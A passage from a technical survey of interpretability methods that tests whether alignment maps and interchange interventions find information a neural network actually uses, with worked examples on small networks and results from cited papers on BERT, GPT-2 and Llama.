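$$G_h = J_h^\top F_p J_h, \qquad F_p = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top.$$

The sensitivity to a direction $v$ is $\sqrt{v^\top G_h v}$. If we add $\alpha v$ to the state, the output distribution shifts by about $\tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}v^\top G_h v$, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. Shafran and Geva tested this prediction with random directions in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the predicted shifts closely matched the actual ones.

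They then asked how many directions matter. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the eigenvalues of $G_h$, which give the squared sensitivities along its main directions, the effective number of directions is

$$\frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If four eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the number is 4. In the language models, it was 8 to 13 in early layers and 37 to 97 in deeper ones. Each model's median was about 1% of the state's dimensions.

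The model may still use directions beyond the few that these figures suggest. If one eigenvalue is 1 and a thousand others are 0.001, the formula also gives about 4, but the thousand weak directions together account for half of the total. Each figure is also calculated for a particular state in a particular context, so the figures don't describe one fixed subspace. Shafran and Geva looked for the direction that best promoted a given concept in each context. In early layers, these directions were nearly at right angles across contexts. They became more similar with depth, but for most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

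Even so, averaging $G_h$ over many contexts gave a useful subspace. Linear probes limited to its 128 most sensitive directions steered the models better, by a median of 17% to 118% depending on the model. Their accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The ordinary probes had thus relied partly on directions that help to recognise a concept but barely affect the output.

A Jacobian describes only small changes, so it can miss information that the network clearly uses. Suppose the two-bit network gave the answer 1 with probability

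$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(h_2 - 0.5)}}.$$

At $h_2 = 1$, this probability is 0.99995, and the sensitivity to the second neuron is about 74 times lower than at the threshold. Yet changing the neuron from 1 to 0 flips the answer. So when a model is very confident, low sensitivity can make even the direction that carries its answer look nearly unused.

Averaging can also hide that later layers use a direction. The Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages the Jacobian over positions and many texts. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), this keeps only the direction's general effect. If a direction raises a token's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the rest, its average effect on that score is zero. Averaging $G_h$ avoids this cancellation because $v^\top G_h v$ is never negative.

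### Erasing a variable

We can also remove a variable from the hidden state and see whether the network gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced this test for linguistic properties in BERT:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden state.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses, by projecting every state onto the classifier's null space.
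3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until none does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the network on the erased states and measure its accuracy.

If $P$ projects onto all the removed directions, the erased state is $h' = h - Ph$. Removing any directions may do some damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They counted BERT as using a property only if erasing it did more harm than removing the random directions.

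The table gives the results for BERT's final layer. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. That is high because the word to be predicted was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | BERT after erasure | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
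| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read well where phrases start and end, but erasing that information did no harm. Erasing parts of speech did far more harm than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is less informative, because the erasure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much harm.

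The result for phrases applies only to this layer and this kind of input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, erasing information about where phrases start or end at the final layer lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, a little more than the random removal did. In the same setting, phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers, so BERT may have finished using this information before the final layer.

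Linear erasure also leaves much of the stored information in place. In the two-neuron network for "p and q", removing one direction should leave a number that depends only on q. If our estimate of that direction is off by one degree, the remaining number is 0.00, 1.00, −0.02 and 0.98 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). All four values differ, so a lookup table can still recover p, though no single threshold can. The test mainly shows whether later layers depend on what a linear classifier can extract, and non-linear layers may recover the rest. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, again with the word visible, probes on the following layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

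### Swapping a component

An interchange intervention through an alignment map $\varphi$ provides another test. If $h_{s \to b}$ is the state after the swap, the swapped component is used if

$$F(h_{s \to b}) \neq F(h_b)$$

for some base and source.

The result of the swap test depends on $\varphi$. Swapping the first neuron of the two-bit network directly never changes the answer, but swapping the first coordinate under the map from the triviality construction often does, because the inverse map changes the second neuron. The swap test therefore can't by itself limit alignment maps to information that later layers use.

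One successful swap shows that later layers use a component, but a series of failed swaps can't rule this out, because a swap might succeed in another context and checking every context is impossible in practice. *Addressing divergent representations* constructs a small network in which the same intervention gives class A or class C depending on a number supplied by the context.

We can't find the used part of a state by testing components one at a time and discarding those that seem to do nothing, because the state may contain several copies of the same information. Suppose the hidden state is $(a, a, a)$ and the network answers with the majority value. Swapping or erasing any one neuron never changes the answer, so each neuron looks unused. But swapping all three makes the network give the source's answer.

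*Parasite Features* reports a case where swapping and erasing give different results. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map to find a variable for whether the last digits produce a carry. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry, a successful swap changes the answer from 91 to 81. Swaps using the trained map often did this, so the component passed the swap test. But when they removed the two dimensions the map used for the carry, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points.

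They took this as strong evidence that ordinary addition doesn't need these dimensions. They also noted that language models can compensate for a missing component, so a small drop doesn't prove that the component is unused.

### Nesting depth in bracket sequences

Whether a network uses a variable can also depend on which part of the network we test. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to continue sequences of nested brackets. In the sequence ([{}]), the nesting depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. To close a bracket correctly, a model needs to identify the most recent bracket that is still open, but it doesn't need the depth.

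A linear probe could still predict the depth from the final state, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. Sharma and colleagues then erased the probe's directions in models trained on harder versions of the task, with more kinds of brackets or deeper nesting. Accuracy on brackets that closed at least ten positions after they opened did not fall.

They found a similar result for distance, the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that describes their nesting. Erasing the two directions most closely tied to distance had no effect, but removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average. Blocking attention to the last unclosed bracket lowered accuracy by 97 points.

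Intervening directly on attention gave a different result for the probes' directions. Each position produces a query, and each position it can attend to produces a key. The more closely a key matches the query, the more attention its position receives. Normally, a closing bracket gives almost all of its attention in the second layer to the last unclosed bracket. When Sharma and colleagues removed 8, 16 or 32 dimensions aligned with the probes from the queries and keys, the share of attention on that bracket fell by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89 respectively. They concluded that attention probably does use the information, but they report no comparison with random directions here, so some of the fall could come from removing that many dimensions of any kind.

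Both results can be right. The probes read the state after the final block, when only the output step remains. If the erasure was also applied there, as the paper's description suggests, it tested only whether the output step uses depth. It could not have affected attention in the final block, which had already been computed.

The accuracy measure could also miss a use of depth. Once a sequence reaches its maximum depth, the next bracket must be a closing one, so depth helps to predict whether the next bracket opens or closes. But Sharma and colleagues measured only whether the model closed brackets correctly. A test on the whole output distribution might have found an effect.

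### Information for later tokens

Attention at later positions can read a token's hidden state from any layer before the last. The state after "The keys" may help the model choose "are" several words later, even if the model would have predicted the same next word after "The key". A test based only on the next token would wrongly count the plural as unused.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, measure this directly. They change a feature $w$ in the state at position $i$ and calculate $d_j$, the resulting KL divergence in the prediction of token $j$. The ratio

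$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

compares the feature's effect on later tokens with its effect on the next one. When Rofin and colleagues calculated it for features of Gemma 2, those with extremely high or low values were more likely than others to concern code and other formal text.

Rofin and colleagues trained small models on children's stories, some with a rule that prevented the error at one position from shaping what the model stored at earlier positions. The rule raised the models' average error from 2.53 to 3.29. These models could still learn simple syntax, but they needed information prepared at earlier positions to predict the stories well.

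We can adapt each test by including later outputs. Shafran and Geva, for example, compared the sensitivity of different kinds of directions by adding up their effects on a series of positions. For the equivalence test, we could use the definition in *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics* (2026), which studies how learning systems change over time. Two states are equivalent up to a horizon $H$ if every allowed test lasting at most $H$ steps gives the same result for both. Extending the horizon can reveal more uses but can't hide any. How far to look may depend on the token, since *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that some positions influence many later ones.

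However, some of what a state stores is not useful later. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so learning to compute something where it is needed can also make the model compute it where it isn't. Rofin and colleagues found evidence of this in a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any moment, some squares have no effect on which moves are legal. Probes could still read these squares better than chance, though less well than the squares that mattered. By analyzing training, the researchers traced this result mostly to the shared weights and, to a lesser extent, to predictions at later positions.

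## Does restricting interventions to used information block the construction?

Restricting interventions to used information blocks the construction in the two-bit network, where forbidding the map to read the unused neuron lowers the best possible IIA from 100% to 50%. For other networks, the result depends on what counts as used. If information counts as used whenever it has any effect on the output, transformers use everything about their prompts and the construction still works. If it counts only when it affects the chosen answer, the rule also rejects algorithms that a network actually follows. An intermediate test requires us to know which parts of the state to examine, which the alignment map was supposed to identify. No published theorem settles the general case, and the calculations on small networks below are our own.

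### Reading only the second neuron

The two-bit network has hidden state $(k,\; a \oplus b)$, and only the second neuron affects the answer. The triviality construction read $a$ and $b$ from the first neuron and wrote $a' \oplus b$ into the second. If the map is no longer allowed to read the first neuron, the state after a swap can depend only on $a \oplus b$ from the base and $a' \oplus b'$ from the source.

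If both of these numbers are 0, the base is (0, 0) or (1, 1), and so is the source. The algorithm gives these answers:

| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The map receives the same two numbers in all four cases, so it must give the same answer each time and is right in two of them. The same is true for the other three combinations of the two numbers, so every map gets exactly 8 of the 16 pairs right, as it would if the first neuron were constant.

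In general, limiting what can be read from a hidden state replaces the state with a summary of it. The condition for inputs that share a hidden state then applies to inputs that share a summary, so the algorithm can match the network on every swap only if inputs with the same summary are interchangeable, both as sources and as bases.

### Limiting what the map may write

We could instead let the map read the whole state and limit what it writes. For example, a swap might have to leave the first neuron at its base value. The map can still send each natural state to $(k, k)$ and use the inverse

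$$\varphi^{-1}(k', k) = \big(k,\; (a' \oplus b) + 0.01(k' + 1)\big)$$

whenever $k' \neq k$. For the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), this gives (2, 0.04), and the network correctly answers 0. The small addition only keeps the recombined states distinct. All 16 pairs come out right.

A stricter rule would require every state an intervention writes to be one that some input produces. The map $\varphi(k,\; a \oplus b) = (a, b)$ satisfies this rule too. Replacing $a$ with $a'$ in the first coordinate gives $(a', b)$, and the inverse map returns the network's ordinary state for the input $(a', b)$.

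| What the map may read | What it may write | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Both neurons | Anything | 100% |
| Both neurons | Only the second neuron | 100% |
| Both neurons | Only states that inputs produce | 100% |
| Only the second neuron | Anything | 50% |

For this algorithm, only the limit on reading makes a difference. The strictest limit on writing rejects some other algorithms. One of these copies the whole input into $v$ and gives the wrong answer whenever $v$ differs from the input. When every written state must belong to some input, the network's answer after a swap is always its normal answer to some input. The best map then writes the source's entire state and gets 12 of the 16 pairs right, while an unrestricted map gets all 16.

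But this rule would also forbid many ordinary experiments. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives an example in which the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. If the source is at $(r, 0)$ and the base is at $(0, r)$, replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's produces $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. The same problem arises for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

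The paper uses a softer limit, called the counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, it averages natural states that have the variable values the swap should produce, and it penalises the map for writing a state far from this average. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based language model, a small penalty brought the written states closer to the natural ones without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training only on a version of the penalty reduced the distance between written and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting maps also worked better on classes outside their training data.

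These are useful improvements, but the penalty doesn't check where the map gets its information. In the two-bit network, the map to $(a, b)$ reads a neuron that the network ignores, yet it writes exactly the states that the penalty favours.

### A weak connection brings the construction back

A small change to the network defeats the limit on reading. Suppose the network answers 1 when

$$s = h_2 + 0.01\,h_1$$

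exceeds 0.5. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give sums of 0.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 0.03, so all four answers are the same as before. But the sums are all different, so a map that reads only $s$ can identify the input.

The original map works unchanged. In its twelve recombined states, the first neuron lies between 11 and 24, so it adds between 0.11 and 0.24 to the sum and never changes the answer. All 16 pairs also have different sums. If the network turns $s$ into a probability, each of these states therefore has its own output distribution, and the construction no longer relies on any difference that the later computation ignores.

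To block the construction again, we have to disregard weak effects. Let the probability of answering 1 be $1/(1 + e^{-(s - 0.5)})$. It is 0.378 for (0, 0) and 0.385 for (1, 1), and it is 0.625 for (1, 0) and 0.627 for (0, 1). The best IIA then depends on how large a difference in probability must be to count as use:

| Threshold | Inputs the map can't tell apart | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | None | 100% |
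| 0.005 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 62.5% |
| 0.01 | (1, 0) and (0, 1); (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 50% |

The network and the algorithm are the same in all three rows. If we raise the weight on the first neuron from 0.01 to 0.1, the two differences in probability grow to about 0.02 and 0.07, and even the highest threshold in the table no longer merges any inputs. Nothing in this network makes one threshold more natural than another. We might be able to choose a threshold using the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found in trained models, but not every model had them.

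### Do transformers use everything about their prompts?

The theorems by Nikolaou and colleagues concern hidden states and leave open whether the last step of a transformer could give two prompts the same output distribution. An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result to outputs. The paper tries to recover the hidden instructions under which a model generated a set of training data, so its argument depends on different instructions giving different distributions.

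The output distribution is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{LN}(r)\big),$$

where $r$ is the last token's final hidden state and $U$ has one row per token in the vocabulary. This is still a real-analytic function of the weights, so we only need one choice of weights that gives two prompts different distributions. We can start with weights that give them different normalised states, then set the first row of $U$ to one of these states, the second row to the other, and the remaining rows to zero. Each prompt then gives its highest score to a different token. Almost every other choice of weights must then separate the prompts too, and the argument about training carries over unchanged.

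The paper offers this as a proof sketch that follows directly from the earlier work, and it has the same limitation of assuming exact arithmetic.

A layer's hidden states together determine the output distribution, so two prompts with different distributions must have inequivalent states at every layer. Given the extension, a rule that merges only states with exactly the same output distribution therefore merges no two prompts, and the map can still read the whole input despite the limit on reading.

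The map can also write its recombined states without relying on ignored differences. The triviality proof finds a small ball of states that all give the right answer. A non-constant real-analytic function takes uncountably many values in any ball, so each recombined state can have its own output distribution and still give the right answer. For a transformer with exact arithmetic, the strict rule therefore blocks nothing that the original theorem allows, at least when the algorithm's variables are all in one layer.

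In practice, outputs reveal a lot about prompts. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir et al., 2025) recovered hidden prompts from a model's next-token probabilities over several generation steps. When an inverter trained on 16 steps was given 32, its recovery rate was 5 to 27 percentage points higher. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) searches for a prompt that reproduces the scores a model gives to possible tokens, and its experiments are consistent with different prompts having different scores. It also points out that different prompts can generate the same text with high probability. The exact probabilities therefore identify a prompt better than the generated text does.

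### Fewer directions can hold the same information

Some published methods discard directions that later layers don't use. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) proposes a linear change of coordinates for finding features in networks. The method first drops directions along which the hidden states barely vary. It then uses derivatives to measure how much each remaining direction affects the next layer, drops those with no effect, and scales the rest by importance. The paper also discusses a version based on effects on the final layer.

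This would remove the first neuron from the original two-bit network. In the network with the weak connection, the method would reduce the two dimensions to one, the sum $h_2 + 0.01h_1$, which still identifies the input.

The same thing happens in larger networks. If we project a finite set of distinct states onto a line, two of them merge only if the line is perpendicular to the difference between them, so almost every line keeps all the states distinct. The second neuron's axis in the original two-bit network is an exception, but tilting it slightly towards the first neuron's axis separates the inputs.

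Shafran and Geva restricted probes to a subspace to which the output is highly sensitive. As the line argument suggests, this subspace probably still identifies most prompts in exact arithmetic. The restriction reduced the probes' accuracy at detecting concepts by only 3%, so much of the information also remains accessible. An alignment map restricted to the same subspace could therefore still use plenty of information about the prompt.

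Such a restriction could still help in practice. Projection shrinks the gaps between states, so a map with limited precision or training data may no longer separate them. Applying the restriction to the RevNet experiments on random networks would show how much it helps. Even without a theorem to support it, the restriction would be useful if IIA fell for random networks but stayed high for trained ones.

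### Merging all states with the same answer

We could avoid the problem of weak effects by ignoring probabilities and treating any two states that produce the same answer as equivalent. This blocks the false algorithm in both versions of the two-bit network, but it also blocks correct algorithms.

In the hand-built equality network, the answer is yes when both pairs match or neither does. Merging all states with the same answer combines these two cases, so the map cannot recover $L$ or $R$. With 16 inputs, each combination of a base answer and a source answer covers 64 base-source pairs. Swapping $L$ should produce a yes for 32 of them and a no for the other 32. The best IIA is therefore 50%, the same as for the false algorithm in the two-bit network, even though the equality network does compute $L$ and $R$.

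This also applies beyond equality. If the map has access only to the answer, an algorithm can match perfectly only if its intermediate variable has the same value for all inputs with the same answer. That rules out most intermediate steps worth finding.

A better test compares parts of a state instead of whole states. We can call two values of a component equivalent if exchanging them never changes the answer, whatever the rest of the state contains. In the equality network, the first two neurons have three possible settings:

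| First two neurons | Answer if the second pair matches | Answer if the second pair differs |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | no |
| (1, 0) | no | yes |
| (0, 1) | no | yes |

The last two rows are the same, so the test merges these settings and keeps (0, 0) separate. The remaining distinction is exactly $L$. Applying the same test to the last two neurons gives $R$.

A map that can read only $L$ and $R$ still reaches 100% IIA for the algorithm with those variables. For the algorithm that copies the first item, the best IIA falls from 62.5% to 50%, because the map can't read any individual item. In the two-bit network, all values of the first neuron are equivalent under the test, so the test rejects the false algorithm there too. The test needs no threshold for the weak connection, because the first neuron's natural values never change the answer.

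### Where do the components come from?

The test worked because we supplied the right components, which were neurons or groups of neurons in both networks. In trained networks, the components rarely correspond to neurons so neatly. If we use the alignment map to choose the components, the triviality construction can pass the test.

Under the construction's map for the original two-bit network, the first coordinate can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Here are the network's answers for each combination with the second coordinate:

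| First coordinate | Second is 0 | Second is 1 | Second is 2 | Second is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The test merges 0 with 2 and 1 with 3. Only the value of $a$ remains distinct, so by this test, the network now uses $a$. We changed only the division of the state into components, not the network or the test. The rule is therefore circular, because we need the components to decide which maps are acceptable and an acceptable map to find the components.

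Formal definitions of use can have the same dependence. *Addressing divergent representations* defines a "behaviorally binary" subspace as one that affects the output only through the signs of its coordinates. This definition assumes that we already have an alignment map and have chosen the subspace's coordinates.

Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar requirement from the philosophy of representation. For part of a system to represent a property, the part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. They suggest that parts found through an alignment map can satisfy the first two conditions, because such a part plays the causal role that the algorithm gives to the variable. But if the map can be any invertible function, the map itself can create this role, as it does for $a$ in the table above.

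### What a fixed division would achieve

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study the case where the components are known. They divide a representation into blocks and assign each variable of the algorithm to one block. They find that a change of coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks exactly when it applies an invertible function within each block and then rearranges the coordinates, keeping track of which ones belong to which variable.

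Mixing blocks can turn an intervention that sets a coordinate to a fixed value into one that copies the value of another coordinate. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are bits in separate blocks, and we replace them with $y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $y_2 = x_2$. Setting $x_1$ to 0 now means setting $y_1$ to the current value of $y_2$.

If alignment maps may change coordinates only within fixed blocks, and every swap replaces whole blocks, the triviality construction cannot use the choice of map to change a swap's effect. Applying an invertible function to a block, swapping the whole block and undoing the function has the same effect as swapping the block directly. With each neuron of the two-bit network as a block, swapping the first neuron leaves the answer at $a \oplus b$, and swapping the second changes it to $a' \oplus b'$. Either swap matches the algorithm on 8 of the 16 pairs, and the weak connection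 does not change these results.

At the other extreme, the whole layer could be one block, with the variables assigned to coordinates inside it. Any invertible map is then allowed, so the triviality theorem applies again. The protection therefore comes entirely from the division into blocks, which Zaghw and colleagues take as given.

Forbidding every map that mixes blocks would also be too strict. In another of their examples, the two variables are $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $x_3 \oplus x_4$. XORing $x_3$ into both $x_1$ and $x_2$ mixes the blocks, but the two copies of $x_3$ cancel, so the first variable keeps its value. Their theorem guarantees only that such a map breaks some abstraction built on the blocks, not necessarily the one we care about.

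To escape the circularity, we need to find blocks without using the algorithm under test. Zaghw and colleagues mention methods that can recover blocks from data under certain assumptions, for example that the blocks vary independently. But blocks can vary independently regardless of what later layers do with them. In the two-bit network, $a$ and $b$ vary independently when all four inputs are equally likely. A sufficiently flexible method of this kind could therefore choose $a$ and $b$ as the blocks, and the false algorithm would pass with an IIA of 100%.

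Information about later layers could help us choose among possible divisions. We might require the blocks to have separate effects on the output, or to stay useful across several tasks. Geiger and colleagues argue that any restriction on maps needs a justification beyond successful intervention, since even the contrived maps give perfect control over the network. They don't propose a single restriction, and they expect the right one to depend on the kind of system and the task.

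In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues likewise recommend deciding case by case. They suggest using linear maps if there is reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise balancing a map's accuracy against its complexity. But limiting a map's complexity is different from limiting it to information the network uses. The weak connection in the two-bit network shows that a map can read only used information and still be arbitrary. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that even a linear map can connect two directions that the network uses for unrelated purposes.

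## Can interventions still create a mechanism that the network lacks?

Yes, a swap can connect information in one part of a hidden state to an effect in another part, even if the network never connects them. A linear map is enough to do this, and sometimes a rotation is enough. A ban on unused information prevents the false link only if the network doesn't use the information. Researchers can also check whether a swap produces unnatural states or triggers unusual activity in later layers, but the triviality construction can pass both checks.

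### Joining a disconnected direction to a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a false link that they call an interpretability illusion. They study swaps along a single direction, given by a vector $v$ of length 1:

$$h_{s \to b} = h_b + \big(v \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,v.$$

The swap changes the output as intended only if the base and source differ along $v$ and moving along $v$ affects the output. But $v$ can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. One is a disconnected direction, whose value differs between inputs but has no effect on later layers. The other is a dormant direction, which can affect the output even though its value is almost the same on every natural input. Swapping along either one alone barely changes the output. Swapping along their sum moves the state in the dormant direction by an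 amount that depends on how the base and source differ in the disconnected one.

A small example is a network that copies a number $x$. Its hidden state is $h = (x, 0, x)$ and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the number to the output.

Let the base be 1 and the source 5, and let $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state (1, 0, 1), which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the source's number. But the swap left the third neuron at 1 and produced the right answer by raising the second neuron to 2, even though that neuron is zero on every natural input.

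Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object identification task. The base and source differed only in the order of the two names at the start, as in "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". A successful swap makes the model name John instead of Mary. They used DAS to find one direction among the hidden neurons of layer 8's feed-forward part (MLP) and another in the hidden state that layer 8 passes on. The table shows how much of the gap between the two names' scores each swap closed, and how often it changed the model's answer.

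| What the swap replaced | Gap closed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's hidden neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

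Replacing all the MLP's neurons did not help, although that also replaces the part along the DAS direction. Replacing only that part closed almost half of the gap. We would expect this if the direction combines a disconnected part with a dormant one, because a full swap gives the dormant part the source's value, which is nearly the same as the base's. The direction in the hidden state worked much better and lost little of its effect when its null-space part was removed. Makelov and colleagues treat it as a real success, supported by earlier work on which attention heads do this task.

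They also connect the illusion to fact editing, in which researchers change a small part of a weight matrix so that a model gives a new answer, for example about where the Eiffel Tower is. A swap along one direction has the same effect as some such edit. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant direction in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which may explain why other researchers found that edits succeed in such layers.

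### Is it wrong to use a null space?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that good representations often have a component in the null space of the next computation, so finding such a component doesn't show that a mechanism is false. Geiger also co-wrote the published version of the paper they criticise.

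They test this on the copying network. The direction (0, 0, 1) picks out the third neuron, which everyone agrees carries the number. This direction is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. With base 1 and source 5, swapping along the whole direction gives an output of 5. Using only the second part in the swap formula gives 1.8, which is 20% of the way from 1 to 5. By Makelov and colleagues' criterion, the correct direction would therefore be an illusion.

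The same calculation for the false direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, gives 2.6, or 40% of the intended change, which is better than the correct direction does. The result also depends on scaling. If the parts are rescaled to length 1, a swap along the part that affects the output gives 5 for both directions, because the output depends only on the state's position along (0, 2, 1). This contradicts Wu and colleagues, who write that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. Neither version of the test separates the true direction from the false one.

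The natural states of this network lie along (1, 0, 1), a line that need not be perpendicular to the null space. In larger networks, too, inputs produce some variation that the next layer uses and some that it ignores. A direction that represents a variable well can include both kinds.

Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak. GPT-2 does the task with 91.6% accuracy, and swaps in the MLP changed at most 4.2% of its answers. They see this as a failure to find any structure, and contrast it with an IIA of about 85% in their own study of the Alpaca model. A rate of 4.2% is too low to justify accepting an algorithm, but their objection doesn't explain why swapping one direction closed almost half the gap when swapping the whole layer closed none of it. If the direction is faithful, some other part of the layer must cancel its effect in the full swap.

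They would find a confirmed case interesting as evidence of "latent causal structure". That is reasonable if we want to know what a network can do under intervention, but it doesn't help explain how the copying network normally copies a number, because its second neuron is always zero when no one intervenes.

### Making gender control verb number

A false link can arise without a dormant direction. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues imagine adding a neuron to a language model that correctly chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and it has no outgoing weights. Adding it doesn't change the model's behavior, but a linear map can now make gender control the verb.

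Here is a version with two numbers. The hidden state is $(g, n)$, where $g$ is the gender neuron and $n$ is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones. The model says "are" when $n$ is positive. Let

$$\varphi(g, n) = (g,\; n - g), \qquad \varphi^{-1}(a, c) = (a,\; a + c).$$

"The man next to the counter" has the state (−1, −1) and the coordinates (−1, 0). "The woman next to the counter" has the state (1, −1) and the coordinates (1, −2). Replacing the man's first coordinate with the woman's gives the coordinates (1, 0), which the inverse map turns into the state (1, 1). The model then outputs "are". The opposite swap gives the state (−1, −3), and the model outputs "is".

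On both swaps, the model follows the invented rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine ones take "are". If we swap the woman's sentence with itself, nothing changes and the model still outputs "is", though the rule requires "are". A test that includes only swaps between a man and a woman would miss this failure. Even a full test would miss the false link if the model and the algorithm agreed on all ordinary inputs.

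With any invertible linear map, a swap of one coordinate has the form

$$h_{s \to b} = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w, \qquad r \cdot w = 1.$$

The map reads along $r$ and writes along $w$. In the gender example, $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, so the map reads only gender but writes to both gender and number.

### When does such a map exist?

Sutter and colleagues prove that the link is possible whenever inputs separate clearly enough along one direction and another direction steers the output. To see what "clearly enough" means, suppose $g$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 for women and between −1.2 and −0.8 for men. All subjects are singular, with $n = -1$. The model reliably outputs "are" when $n$ is above 0.5 and "is" when it is below −0.5. The map writes along $(1, \lambda)$.

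A swap from a woman's sentence into a man's changes $g$ by at least 1.6 and must raise $n$ by more than 1.5, so $\lambda$ must be above 0.94. A swap between two men's sentences changes $g$ by at most 0.4 and must change $n$ by less than 0.5, so $\lambda$ must be below 1.25. Setting $\lambda = 1$ meets both conditions.

The theorem makes the same comparison for any two directions that aren't parallel:

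$$\frac{M + T}{2D} < \frac{G}{S}.$$

Here $M$ is the largest natural value along the steering direction, $G$ is the smallest distance from a natural state to a steering threshold, and $S$ is the largest variation within one class along the direction that separates the classes. The thresholds are $\pm T$ for steering and $\pm D$ for separating the classes. In the example, the left side is 1.5/1.6 ≈ 0.94 and the right side is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The proof also requires the network to give the algorithm's answer on ordinary inputs, because swaps within a class leave the output unchanged.

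For rotations, $r$ and $w$ are the same vector of length 1, so the map can't amplify a weak signal. The second theorem therefore requires a wider separation, with $D$ greater than $M + T$, and limits the variation within each class along both directions. The gender neuron above doesn't qualify, because 0.8 is less than 1.5. If its values were −2 and 2, a swap along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ would work. It would turn the man's state (−2, −1) into (0, 1), which gives "are", and the woman's state (2, −1) into (0, −3), which gives "is". (The published proof subtracts the two directions, which moves states the wrong way, but adding them works under the same conditions.)

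### False links in real language models

Real models don't have an added gender neuron, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps to find suitable directions. Each map rotated the whole hidden state at one position and then applied an invertible linear change to two of the new coordinates. A swap replaced one of these two coordinates. Sutter and colleagues compared these maps with plain rotations.

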